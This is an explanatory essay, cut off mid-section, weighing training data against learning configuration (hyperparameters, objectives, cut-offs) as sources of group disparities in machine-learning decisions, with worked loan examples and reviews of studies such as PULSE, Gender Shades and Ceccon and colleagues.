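# Training data or learning configuration: which is the main source of discrimination in data-driven software?

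## The two explanations and the terms they use

The developer of data-driven software supplies records of past cases, and a learning algorithm infers a decision rule that fits them. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule, for instance that the bank refuses anyone whose income is below a given figure. Lenders use data-driven software to predict defaults, tax authorities to pick returns for audit, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

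In *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations*, Robles Herrera, Monjezi and colleagues (2024) give two examples of data-driven software that treated groups of people unequally: a hiring algorithm at Amazon that rejected women disproportionately, and an algorithm that selected Black taxpayers claiming the earned income tax credit for audit far more often than claimants of other races.

Researchers explain discrimination in data-driven software in two ways. Many trace it mainly to the training data, because the records reflect past inequality and the software learns it. Others point to the learning configuration, which is everything the developer sets about the learning process apart from the data. They argue that these settings can create, enlarge or remove much of the inequality while the data stay the same.

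### From loan records to a decision

A bank that wants software to approve or refuse loans begins with data, which consists of records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, such as income, employment and postcode, and a label for whether the borrower repaid. Some features may be protected attributes, such as sex or race, on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. "Repaid" is the favourable label because the software approves applicants it predicts will repay.

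The developer then cleans the records by filling gaps, turning categories into numbers and perhaps dropping columns. This pre-processing changes the data, but the developer decides how, so it belongs partly to the data and partly to the configuration.

The next choices make up the learning configuration itself. The developer picks a learning algorithm, such as a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, or a neural network, which also needs an architecture (the number of layers and the number of units in each). The developer also chooses an objective, which is the quantity to minimise during training, such as the share of wrong predictions. A random seed fixes the outcome of any random steps in the algorithm. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the maximum depth of the tree.

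Hyperparameters differ from the parameters that the algorithm learns, which in a decision tree include the feature to test at each branch. Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*, stress that developers cannot derive good hyperparameters directly from the data or calculate them with a formula. Developers instead try values and check the results on a validation set, a portion of the records kept out of training. In the software library that these researchers examined, a random forest (a collection of decision trees whose answers the algorithm averages) has 18 hyperparameters.

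The trained model gives each new applicant a score, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off. The cut-off is also part of the configuration, even though it is set after training. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses credit scores to show why it matters. If the score is independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome, every cut-off gives the groups the same error rates. Otherwise, the size of the gap between their error rates can depend on the cut-off the bank chooses.

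Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues write the finished model as M<sub>h</sub>(θ | D), where D is the dataset, h the chosen hyperparameters and θ the parameters that training finds. Any inequality in the model's decisions therefore depends on D and h together. Training always requires both data and a configuration, so it is hard to define what would make either one the "main source."

### Measuring a disparity

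A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a model's decisions or errors. The most common measures in this literature are based on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants the model approves. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it approves. A qualified applicant is one who repays, or in practice one who is recorded as having repaid.

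The equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the gap between two groups in the true positive rate. The average odds difference (AOD) is the mean of that gap and the gap in the false positive rate:

EOD = |TPR<sub>A</sub> − TPR<sub>B</sub>|

AOD = ( |TPR<sub>A</sub> − TPR<sub>B</sub>| + |FPR<sub>A</sub> − FPR<sub>B</sub>| ) / 2

Suppose that each group sends the bank 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants.

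| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants approved | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.10 |

The EOD is 0.20 and the AOD is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. The bank turns away 40 good borrowers from group B and 20 from group A.

Both measures are based on work by Hardt, Price and Srebro. Their stricter standard, equalized odds, requires true positive and false positive rates to match across groups. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match, so a model can have an EOD of zero even if it approves unqualified loan applicants at very different rates across groups.

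Two details of calculation can mislead anyone who compares published figures, and the first is the sign. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), a widely used toolkit, subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's and keeps the minus signs. For the bank above, this changes only the sign of the result, since both gaps run the same way. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which the gaps run in opposite directions, with true positive rates of 0.7 and 0.4 and false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4. Averaging the absolute gaps gives an AOD of 0.25, while averaging the signed gaps gives only 0.05 in size, because they partly cancel.

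The other detail is the denominator, which is normally the number of qualified members of the group for the true positive rate and the number of unqualified members for the false positive rate. The formulas in Robles Herrera and colleagues and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues divide by the size of the whole group instead. For the bank above, that would halve the EOD to 0.10 and the AOD to 0.075. It can also produce a gap where none exists. If 150 of 200 applicants in one group and 50 of 200 in the other are qualified, and the bank approves 80% of the qualified applicants in each, the standard EOD is zero, but the printed formula gives 120/200 − 40/200 = 0.40. Both papers describe the measures in words as differences in true and false positive rates, so the error is probably in the notation.

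Neither measure suits every purpose. *FairBalance* (2021) points out that no notion of fairness is best in all cases. It also notes an advantage of equalized odds, that a perfectly accurate model always satisfies it. But "accurate" here means matching the recorded labels. If those labels are systematically wrong in a way that disadvantages one group (label bias), a model that reproduces them exactly will still score zero, the best possible score.

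### Why a disparity is not yet discrimination

An EOD of 0.20 is a difference in outcomes, and in a small sample it may be due to chance. If each group had ten qualified applicants, with eight approved in one group and six in the other, the gap would mean very little. Even a statistically reliable gap does not establish whether anyone was wronged.

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) uses a 1996 definition by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. A system discriminates unfairly, on their account, if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or gives them an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". The definition requires both a loss and bad grounds for it. Stinson once supervised an exam for which the university had sorted students into halls by surname. Of the roughly 80 students in the hall for the letter Z, all but one were Asian. Nobody lost anything,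 because the hall had the same desks, light and paper as the others. Alphabetical order did cause harm in 2020, when Toronto-area school boards used it to fill online classes and then ran short of teachers. Pupils at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks for school to start, and most of those under Z were Chinese-Canadian.

People who are refused loans clearly lose something, so the dispute is about whether the grounds for refusal are reasonable. For example, the model may give lower scores to applicants with short credit histories, which are more common in group B. Whether that justifies refusing people who would have repaid is a moral question that can't be settled by measuring error rates. Courts also consider legal questions, such as whether the lender had a legitimate need for the practice that produces the gap, and the tests vary by statute.

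The reverse inference also fails. Robles Herrera and colleagues concede that software can pass the EOD and AOD tests and still harm a vulnerable group.

### The claim that data come first

Robles Herrera and colleagues give the plainest recent statement of the data-first view, even though they study hyperparameters. They write that the input dataset is "arguably the main source of discrimination in data-driven software", and add that the training process may amplify or suppress the discrimination already present. The remark appears in a paragraph on the limits of their work, and they do not test it. Their experiments could not have tested it, because they were designed to predict a model's disparity from its hyperparameters and did not measure how much of that disparity the data account for. The remark is best read as a report of what many in the field assume.

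The best-known dispute over that assumption began in June 2020 over a program called PULSE. Menon, Damian and colleagues built it at Duke University to turn a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one (*PULSE*, 2020). Many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurry picture, so the program cannot recover the original. Instead, it searches the faces that StyleGAN, an existing image generator, can produce until it finds one that shrinks to the blurry input. StyleGAN had learned to generate faces from a collection of photographs called Flickr-Faces-HQ. On 20 June, a Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man.

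Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied to the uproar that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the dataset consisted mainly of pictures of white people, and that the exact same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes her reply and reports that by the end of the week LeCun had apologized for the way he had communicated and left Twitter.

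The online magazine The Gradient preserved the more useful, technical part of the exchange. LeCun protested that he had never written "only". He named five causes of societal bias in these systems: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the result. He argued that hand-designed features had been a primary cause of bias seven years earlier, but that engineers now fed raw inputs to generic neural networks, which greatly reduced bias from features and architecture. "This leaves us with data as the primary source of bias," he concluded. His argument works by elimination, but he gave no reason to rule out the objective or deployment, which were on his own list.

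Other researchers raised similar objections. Maxim Raginsky called the ranking a bold assertion that needed proof, since learning in general depends on how data, architecture, algorithm and objective interact. Yoav Goldberg accepted that biased data make biased systems but added that some systems are biased regardless of data, and that systems trained on slightly biased data often amplify the bias. (Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar argument in an essay the following year.) When LeCun recommended equalising how often each category of person appears during training, Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that this is also an algorithmic choice.

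El Mahdi El Mhamdi wrote that if a model is trained on the whole American population with an objective that penalises squared errors, almost everyone will look white, whereas with one that penalises absolute errors, more people might look Black. The direction of his example is doubtful, because squared errors pull predictions towards the average and absolute errors pull them towards the median. Where most faces are light, the median face is light and the average is a little darker. His underlying point still holds, because the two objectives do give different answers on the same dataset.

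Gebru herself was not claiming that settings matter more than data. VentureBeat quotes the message of a tutorial she had just given, that fairness "is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math" but also about society. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, illustrated a similar point in *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter that the quarrel prompted. His example is a system with faultless data and a faultless model that helps lenders set interest rates on payday loans, which in California can reach 459 percent. The system would still especially hurt Black Americans, who use these loans disproportionately, and the fault would lie in the decision to build it.

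Much of the heat in the argument came from this mismatch. The sociologist Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, notes that participants meant very different things by "bias" without saying so. He also notes that AI developers had made statements like LeCun's many times before, and that blaming the data can serve as a defence for developers because it places the fault outside their own work.

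### What later tests of the case found

LeCun's narrower claim, that the white faces came from the photographs, can be tested. Menon and colleagues ran the first checks and added them to their paper after the dispute. They widened and narrowed the region in which PULSE searches and restarted the search from many random points, but neither seemed to change the result. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of test pictures of Black people and 83.4% of test pictures of white people, a difference too small to explain what users had seen. That left StyleGAN as the possible source. They cited an earlier count in which 72.6% of its generated faces were white, and added that generators of this type tend to reproduce only part of the variety in their training data, which may make an imbalance worse.

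*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) examined that suspicion on a later version of the generator. The generated faces kept the racial mix of the training photographs, whether or not it was balanced, which supports LeCun's view. But the study also varied truncation, a setting that keeps the generator close to its most typical outputs to get cleaner pictures. More truncation made the racial mix of the faces more imbalanced, even though the training data stayed the same.

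Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest test, in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They trained five sharpening methods, including PULSE, on two sets of photographs, one balanced across seven racial categories and the other more than 80% white, to imitate a common celebrity dataset. They measured how unevenly each method's failures to preserve a person's apparent race were spread across the categories, with zero meaning perfectly even.

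| Method | Trained on mostly white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| pSp | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| fair-pSp (pSp modified for fairness) | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Posterior Sampling | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DDRM | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Balanced photographs improved every method, and for DDRM they removed nearly all the unevenness. Yet on the same mostly white photographs, the methods' scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.70, a spread as wide as the largest change that balancing the data produced in any one method. Posterior Sampling did better with skewed data than PULSE did with balanced data. The balanced set was also about four times larger (some 87,000 pictures against 20,000), so part of the gain in the right-hand column may come from size.

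The evidence supported LeCun's general claim better than his prediction about Senegal. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also gave PULSE images too blurred to carry any information about race. When trained on mostly white faces, PULSE returned almost only white faces, as LeCun would have expected. After training on the balanced set, it returned no white faces, and nearly all the faces it did return fell into two of the seven categories, Southeast Asian and Latino.

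## How training data carry discrimination into a model

The dispute over PULSE was mostly about the underrepresentation of some groups in the training photographs. Training data can also disadvantage a group through label bias, where labels record the wrong outcome for some of its members, and through proxies, which are features that reveal who belongs to the group. These three problems often occur together, and the harm from label bias depends heavily on whether the data also contain proxies.

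### Label bias

Label bias has many ordinary causes. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025) gives the example of American crime data, which are skewed against Black citizens because police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods. Medical records can be skewed too, since people with poor access to care often go undiagnosed and are therefore recorded as healthy. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta et al., 2025) adds the case of an inexperienced radiologist at a hospital that mainly serves one population. A developer can cause a similar problem by choosing the wrong outcome to predict.

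A learning algorithm cannot distinguish wrong labels from right ones, so it fits both. For example, suppose the loan applicants in groups A and B have records that look alike in income, employment and everything else that matters, and 60% of each group are qualified. If the records wrongly show 20% of the qualified members of group B as defaulters, group B's recorded repayment rate falls to 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, while group A's stays at 0.60.

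A well-fitted model scores each applicant by the share of similar past applicants recorded as having repaid. If the features include a proxy for group, the model in effect compares applicants with similar past applicants from their own group, so members of A score 0.60 and members of B score 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves everyone in A and rejects everyone in B. The EOD is 1, the largest possible value, although the two groups are equally creditworthy.

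Without a proxy, the model can't separate the groups and gives everyone the pooled rate, which is (0.60 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.54 if the groups are the same size. The bank approves both groups and the EOD is zero, even though the labels are just as wrong as before.

The result also depends on the cut-off and the size of the error. The false labels lowered group B's rate by only 0.12, but the gap in decisions became total because the cut-off of 0.5 lies between 0.48 and 0.60. A bank with a cut-off of 0.45 would approve everyone, whether or not its model used a proxy. If the records misreported fewer than one in six of group B's qualified applicants, the group's rate would stay above 0.5 and nobody would lose a loan.

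An EOD of zero can also hide serious harm. If the records misreported more than a third of group B's qualified applicants and the data contained no proxy, the pooled rate would drop below 0.5 and the bank would refuse everyone in both groups.

### Proxies

A proxy can be a single feature, such as the first name on a job application, or a combination of features, such as the websites a person has visited. Because of proxies, deleting the column for sex or race rarely keeps that information from the model. Researchers measure the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features. They report its AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

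Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, derived the general rule behind the loan example. By the law of total probability, the rate for people with features x is an average of the rates in each group, weighted by how probable those features make membership of each:

P(y | x) = P(A | x) · P(y | x, A) + P(B | x) · P(y | x, B)

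For the loan applicants, this gives a score of 0.60 − 0.12q, where q is the probability, given the features, that the applicant belongs to group B. A perfect proxy makes q either 0 or 1. With no proxy and equal groups, q is 0.5 for everyone. The score drops below the cut-off of 0.5 once q exceeds five-sixths, so applicants from group B can be refused loans even if the proxy is imperfect. Some members of group A would also be refused if their records resembled those of group B.

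Jones and colleagues then tested the rule on five medical image collections, covering skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. They paired each collection with each attribute it recorded (sex, age, race or skin type), which gave eleven combinations. The AUC for predicting the group ranged from 0.642 for sex in one set of retinal images to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. For each combination, they relabelled 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels.

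Where the AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy for either group. Accuracy for the mislabelled group mostly recovered because the model applied to it what it had learned from the other group's correct labels. As the AUC rose, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group and stayed roughly the same for the other. All six combinations above 0.9 involved chest X-rays, so the type of image may explain part of the pattern.

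Jones and colleagues also checked when a model starts to use a proxy. They froze each trained model and retrained only its last layer to predict the protected attribute, to measure how much information about the group the model had kept. Models trained on the false labels kept more of this information when the images contained more of it. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relation between the two. The information was in the images either way, but the false labels made it useful for prediction.

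### Underrepresentation

Most learning algorithms minimise the total error over all records, and a group with few records adds little to that total. This does harm mainly when the same features mean different things in different groups, because no single rule then suits everybody.

Suppose 40% of applicants with short credit histories repay in group A and 70% in group B, perhaps because many people in B are recent immigrants with sound finances. If the two groups supply equal numbers of these records and the model has no proxy for group membership, the pooled repayment rate is 55% and the bank approves all these applicants. If group B supplies only a tenth of the records, the pooled rate is 43% and the bank refuses them all. Group B then loses many good borrowers, and its true positive rate falls more than group A's if short histories are more common in B. A proxy would help the smaller group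 in this case, because the model could recognise its members and score them at 70%.

The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. They assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to give a fairly even mix of sexes and skin types. The programs misclassified between 20.8% (Microsoft) and 34.7% (IBM) of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

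Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two public collections that researchers used to test such programs, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. To check whether poor photographs could explain the errors, they looked only at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses, and found the same pattern. They suggested that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data. They could not test this, because none of the three companies disclosed its training data.

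Many readers nevertheless took the study as proof that skewed training data caused the errors. Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. The follow-up audit *Actionable Auditing* found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Such quick improvement shows that the gap was not inevitable, but error rates measured from outside the companies can't show how much of the improvement came from new training photographs and how much from a new model or cut-off.

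Later work made the role of training data less certain. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites an analysis in which skin type itself had a minimal effect on classification, and notes that the causes of the accuracy gaps remained poorly understood. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) calls it speculation that gender-balanced training data should remove or greatly reduce the gender gap. The Pew Research Center had already tested a version of that idea. According to *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021), Pew trained all its models on equal numbers of women and men, but each was still at least somewhat more accurate for one gender than for the other.

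Representation still matters for images. In the face-sharpening experiment by Laszkiewicz and colleagues, balanced photographs improved every method. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) found that gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis. These studies leave open how underrepresentation compares with other faults in data.

### Comparing the three on the same datasets

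Ceccon and colleagues made that comparison by damaging datasets on purpose. They used seven that are popular in fairness research, five of them tables and two of them collections of medical images:

- Adult: American census records, used to predict an income above $50,000
- COMPAS: defendants' records, used to predict reoffending
- Crime: American communities, used to predict violent crime rates
- Folktables: newer census data, used to predict employment
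- German: loan applications, used to predict credit risk
- NIH: chest X-rays, used to predict disease
- Fitzpatrick17k: skin photographs, used to predict whether a condition is a tumour

They studied Adult twice, once by gender and once by marital status, which gives eight comparisons. For the tables they trained three kinds of model: logistic regression (which adds up weighted features to get a score), random forests and support vector classifiers (which draw a boundary between the two classes). For the images they used neural networks. None of the models had a component meant to improve fairness or received the protected attribute as input.

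To create underrepresentation, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records. To create label bias, they flipped 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable. They measured proxies by AUC, as Jones and colleagues had. To weaken the proxies, they repeatedly deleted the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute and retrained, until the group could no longer be predicted. They altered only the training and validation records, not the test records, and repeated each run ten times with different random seeds.

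Ceccon and colleagues call these test sets unbiased, meaning only that they added no damage to them. Any errors already in the census or court records remain. Their main measure, equal opportunity (EO), is the EOD with its sign kept, so a positive value means the disadvantaged group does worse. The table gives their averages for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images.

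| Dataset and attribute | EO, data unaltered | EO, group removed | EO, 20% of labels flipped | EO, all labels flipped | Proxy strength (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
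| German, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH, gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the disadvantaged group completely from the training data made little difference in most rows. On Folktables, a model trained without any non-white people's records treated non-white people in the test set just as a model trained on everyone did. The gap grew significantly only for gender on Adult, from 0.08 to 0.21, and for gender on the chest X-rays, from 0.01 to 0.06. The X-ray result is in the same direction as the one Larrazabal and colleagues found.

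Even on Adult, removing 80% of the women left the gap at 0.09. Adult has tens of thousands of records, so the remaining fifth was still a couple of thousand women, probably enough for a model to learn from. Nearly all of the increase in the gap came when those women were removed too.

Flipping labels had a much larger effect. On Adult, flipping a fifth of women's favourable labels produced the same gap as deleting every woman from the training data. On the chest X-rays, flipping all of the group's favourable labels raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.48. That extreme case helps explain the mechanism, but hardly any real dataset mislabels every qualified member of a group, so the 20% column is a better guide to practice. The increase there was statistically significant in four of the eight rows.

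Proxy strength explains much of the difference between rows. The four comparisons with an AUC above 0.9 ended with the four largest gaps when all labels were flipped. On Folktables, where the features predict race poorly and about 89% of people are white, flipping every favourable label of non-white people lowered their true positive rate only from 0.79 to 0.66. White people's rate fell too, from 0.83 to 0.75. As in the loan example without a proxy, one group's false labels harmed both groups. When Ceccon and colleagues deleted correlated features from Adult and Folktables, the gap grew more slowly as they flipped more labels.

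The COMPAS results show that the gap alone can be misleading. When every favourable label of Black defendants was flipped, the EO was 0.15, slightly below its starting value, but the true positive rate had fallen from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants and from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants. The support vector classifier predicted that every defendant would reoffend, which gave it a perfect EO of zero.

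Strong proxies alone do not necessarily create large gaps. A classifier can identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost without error, yet the gap with unaltered labels was 0.01. The large gaps that Adult (by marital status) and Crime show before any damage to the data probably stem from differences in recorded outcomes, which are by far the widest in these two datasets. In Adult, 45% of married people earn more than $50,000, against 7% of unmarried people. A model that can recognise a group with few recorded successes tends to score its members lower, including the successful ones. These figures can't establish whether the difference in outcomes is itself a product of discrimination, and Ceccon and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from accurate data about unequal groups.

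### Is more representative data the cure?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasised underrepresentation in training data and that label bias is more critical. They also claim that when a fifth of a group's favourable labels are wrong, the group may do better if the developer leaves it out of the training data. The loan example shows how this could happen. A model trained only on group A would score all similar applicants at 0.60 and approve those in group B, while a model trained on both groups, with a proxy available, would reject them.

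The evidence for the stronger claim is weak. With a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation. The exception was marital status in the Adult dataset, where leaving out unmarried people had narrowed the gap even with the original labels.

The underrepresentation result is also limited in scope, because Ceccon and colleagues removed a group's records without regard to their labels, so the remaining records still looked like the group as a whole. Real data often go missing selectively. A bank, for instance, knows who repaid only among the people it approved. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), a mathematical treatment of underrepresentation and label bias, models this by letting a group's favourable cases go missing more often than its unfavourable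 ones. In the loan example, if half of group B's qualified applicants never entered the records, its recorded rate would be 30 / (30 + 40), or about 0.43. A model with a proxy would then reject the whole group, even though every remaining label was correct.

The result therefore does not refute the face-analysis research. In tables of incomes and jobs, one rule may serve two groups reasonably well, and a model can apply what it learned from one to the other. A face-analysis model has to learn appearance, which differs between groups, so leaving one out risks more harm. The experiment does undermine the habit of treating representation as the general remedy, because adding records helps a group only if those records are soundly labelled. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend that developers who have only a little well-labelled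 data from a disadvantaged group use it to test the model, where it can reveal a gap, before using it for training.

In their appendix, removing all women from Adult raised the gap to 0.21 with logistic regression, 0.25 with a support vector classifier and 0.30 with a random forest. Removing all unmarried people lowered it to 0.29 with logistic regression and 0.16 with a random forest. Each removal changed the data in the same way for every algorithm, so the choice of algorithm, which is part of the learning configuration, also affected the size of the gap.

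### When the cut-off depends on the same bad labels

Developers usually set the cut-off using a validation set, and if its labels contain the same errors as the training labels, those errors enter the software a second time. Stanley and colleagues separated the effects of training and validation label errors using about 192,000 mammograms, which a neural network sorted into dense and less dense breast tissue. They grouped the images by make of scanner, which is not a protected attribute but which a classifier could identify perfectly. For one make at a time, they took 30% of the patients in the milder of the two dense categories and relabelled their images "less dense". They then set the cut-off so that 10% of the validation images labelled "less dense" would count as dense, first with correct validation labels and then with labels corrupted in the same way as the training labels.

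The results depended on the size of the group. Fujifilm scanners supplied 2.7% of the images. Spoiling the training labels of these images reduced their true positive rate from 0.923 to 0.750 when the validation labels were correct, and to 0.728 when they were not. The validation labels made little difference because the other 97% of the images largely determined the cut-off.

Hologic scanners supplied 89% of the images, and nearly all the harm to this group came from the cut-off. Its true positive rate fell only from 0.915 to 0.898 when the validation labels were correct, but dropped to 0.518 when they were corrupted, while the rates for the two smaller groups stayed above 0.82. The corrupted labels marked many dense images as "less dense". The network correctly gave these images high scores, but each one counted as a false positive, so the cut-off had to rise to keep the false positive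 rate at 10%.

In the Hologic case, a developer could have prevented most of the disparity by using a small, carefully checked validation set, without correcting any training labels. The problem began in the data, but a configuration step caused most of the disparity. Stanley and colleagues tested only one error rate in one direction, and their result for groups of scanners has yet to be shown for groups of patients.

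### Measuring unfairness in the data before training

If disparities come mainly from the data, a developer should be able to predict them by examining the data. Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) examined how far this works in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*. They used two measures that apply to both labels and predictions. Statistical parity difference is the share of favourable outcomes in one group minus the share in the other, and disparate impact is the ratio of those shares. They calculated both measures from the labels in the training data and from the model's predictions on the test data.

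Shome and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including German, COMPAS and Adult, which gave eight cases because some datasets have two protected attributes. For each case, they trained and evaluated four learning algorithms on 50 random divisions of the data, for a total of 1,600 cycles. They then tested whether the divisions with more unequal labels also produced models with more unequal predictions.

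Training on 60% of the available training records made the samples differ more from one another, and a correlation then often appeared. For race on COMPAS with logistic regression, it was about 0.7. But the relation appeared mainly in the smaller datasets. On German and COMPAS, which have 1,000 and about 6,000 records, 13 of 16 correlations were statistically significant, compared with 2 of 16 on the three larger datasets.

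The relation weakened further when the researchers used all the training records. Most correlations fell close to zero, and for race in the Adult dataset they turned negative, reaching −0.58 with a decision tree. Shome and colleagues take this to mean that models with enough data can avoid some of the bias in their training labels.

These results could arise even if the models corrected nothing. Large random samples from the same dataset are nearly identical, so the unfairness of the labels hardly varies and there is little for the models' unfairness to correlate with. Negative values could also arise because every record in the training set is missing from the test set, so an unusually wide gap in one tends to go with a narrow gap in the other.

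The relation also disappeared when the researchers varied the number of features. Their two data measures depend only on labels and group membership, so adding or removing features does not change them, but it can change the model's decisions a great deal. Shome and colleagues therefore advise developers who experiment with features to test for fairness both before and after training.

They also assume that a model is unlikely to show more bias than its training data, reasoning that it cannot become biased against a group if the data are unbiased. This is wrong for the measures they use. Suppose that 60% of applicants in both groups repay and every label is correct, so there is no disparity in the data, but the features predict repayment perfectly in group A and carry no information about it in group B. If the model can distinguish the groups, qualified applicants in group A score 1, unqualified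 applicants in group A score 0, and everyone in group B scores 0.60. A cut-off of 0.5 leads the bank to approve every qualified applicant in both groups, but raising it to 0.7 excludes everyone in group B while every qualified applicant in group A is still approved.

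## How hyperparameters change disparities when the data stay the same

In the last example, a bank with flawless labels created a disparity by raising its cut-off. Hyperparameters can have a similar effect. Researchers study this by training hundreds or thousands of models on the same dataset with different settings and comparing their disparities.

### Why one setting can affect two groups differently

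A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort training records into final groups called leaves. It scores each new applicant by the repayment rate of the leaf they land in. The minimum leaf size is the smallest number of training records a leaf may hold. Developers raise it so that predictions don't rest on a handful of people, but a high minimum also stops the tree from learning patterns that hold only for a small group.

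Suppose the bank has 10,000 records, of which only 200 come from group B.

| | Group A: records | Group A: repaid | Group B: records | Group B: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 8,900 | 7,120 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Short credit history | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |

The tree first separates long histories from short ones, because history length predicts repayment best. If the minimum leaf size is 50, the tree can then use a proxy for group membership to split the short histories again. Among people with short histories, members of B score 0.70 and members of A score 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves everyone except members of A with short histories.

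If the developer raises the minimum to 250, those 100 members of B can no longer have their own leaf. They share one with 900 members of A, where everyone scores 0.43, so the bank refuses all 1,000. Group B's true positive rate falls from 1 to 80/150, or 0.53, while group A's stays at 7,120/7,480, or 0.95. The EOD rises from 0.05 to 0.42. Accuracy falls only from 78.1% to 77.7% because group B is so small, so a developer who chooses settings by accuracy would have little reason to notice the disparity.

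A high minimum harms a small group that really differs from the majority, but it protects a small group whose labels are wrong. In the earlier example of label bias, a low minimum would let the tree isolate group B and refuse everyone in it, while a high minimum would force the tree to pool B with A and approve both.

A random forest, which averages many trees, has another setting that can affect disparities, the number of features each split may choose from. The algorithm draws that many features at random for each split so that the trees differ from one another. Common limits are the square root or the base-2 logarithm of the total number of features. The Adult census data has 14 features, so both limits round down to three, and any given feature, including the strongest predictor of income, is unavailable at 11 out of 14 splits on average. The tree then has to use the best of the features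 drawn, which may be a proxy for sex, such as the column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife. Over many trees, proxies can end up with more weight than they would have if every split could use the best feature.

Even combining the trees can create a gap. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, a 2022 study of 168 ensemble models from the data-science site Kaggle, examines whether fair models can combine into an unfair ensemble. They can, for example, when three models decide by majority vote on three qualified applicants in each of two groups. In group A, each model wrongly refuses a different person, and in group B all three refuse the same person. Every model approves two of three applicants in both groups, so each has an EOD of zero. But the vote approves all three people in group A and only two in group B, which gives an EOD of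 0.33.

### The first experiment

Chakraborty, Xia and colleagues were the first to observe that hyperparameters influence fairness, according to Robles Herrera and colleagues. In *Software Engineering for Fairness* (2019), Chakraborty's team trained logistic regression and decision trees on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data and tuned four hyperparameters of each algorithm, such as the decision tree's minimum leaf size. They used an optimiser called FLASH to seek a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate, AOD and EOD. FLASH chose which settings to try by using a quick model of how earlier settings had affected the results. The team used 70% of the records for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test.

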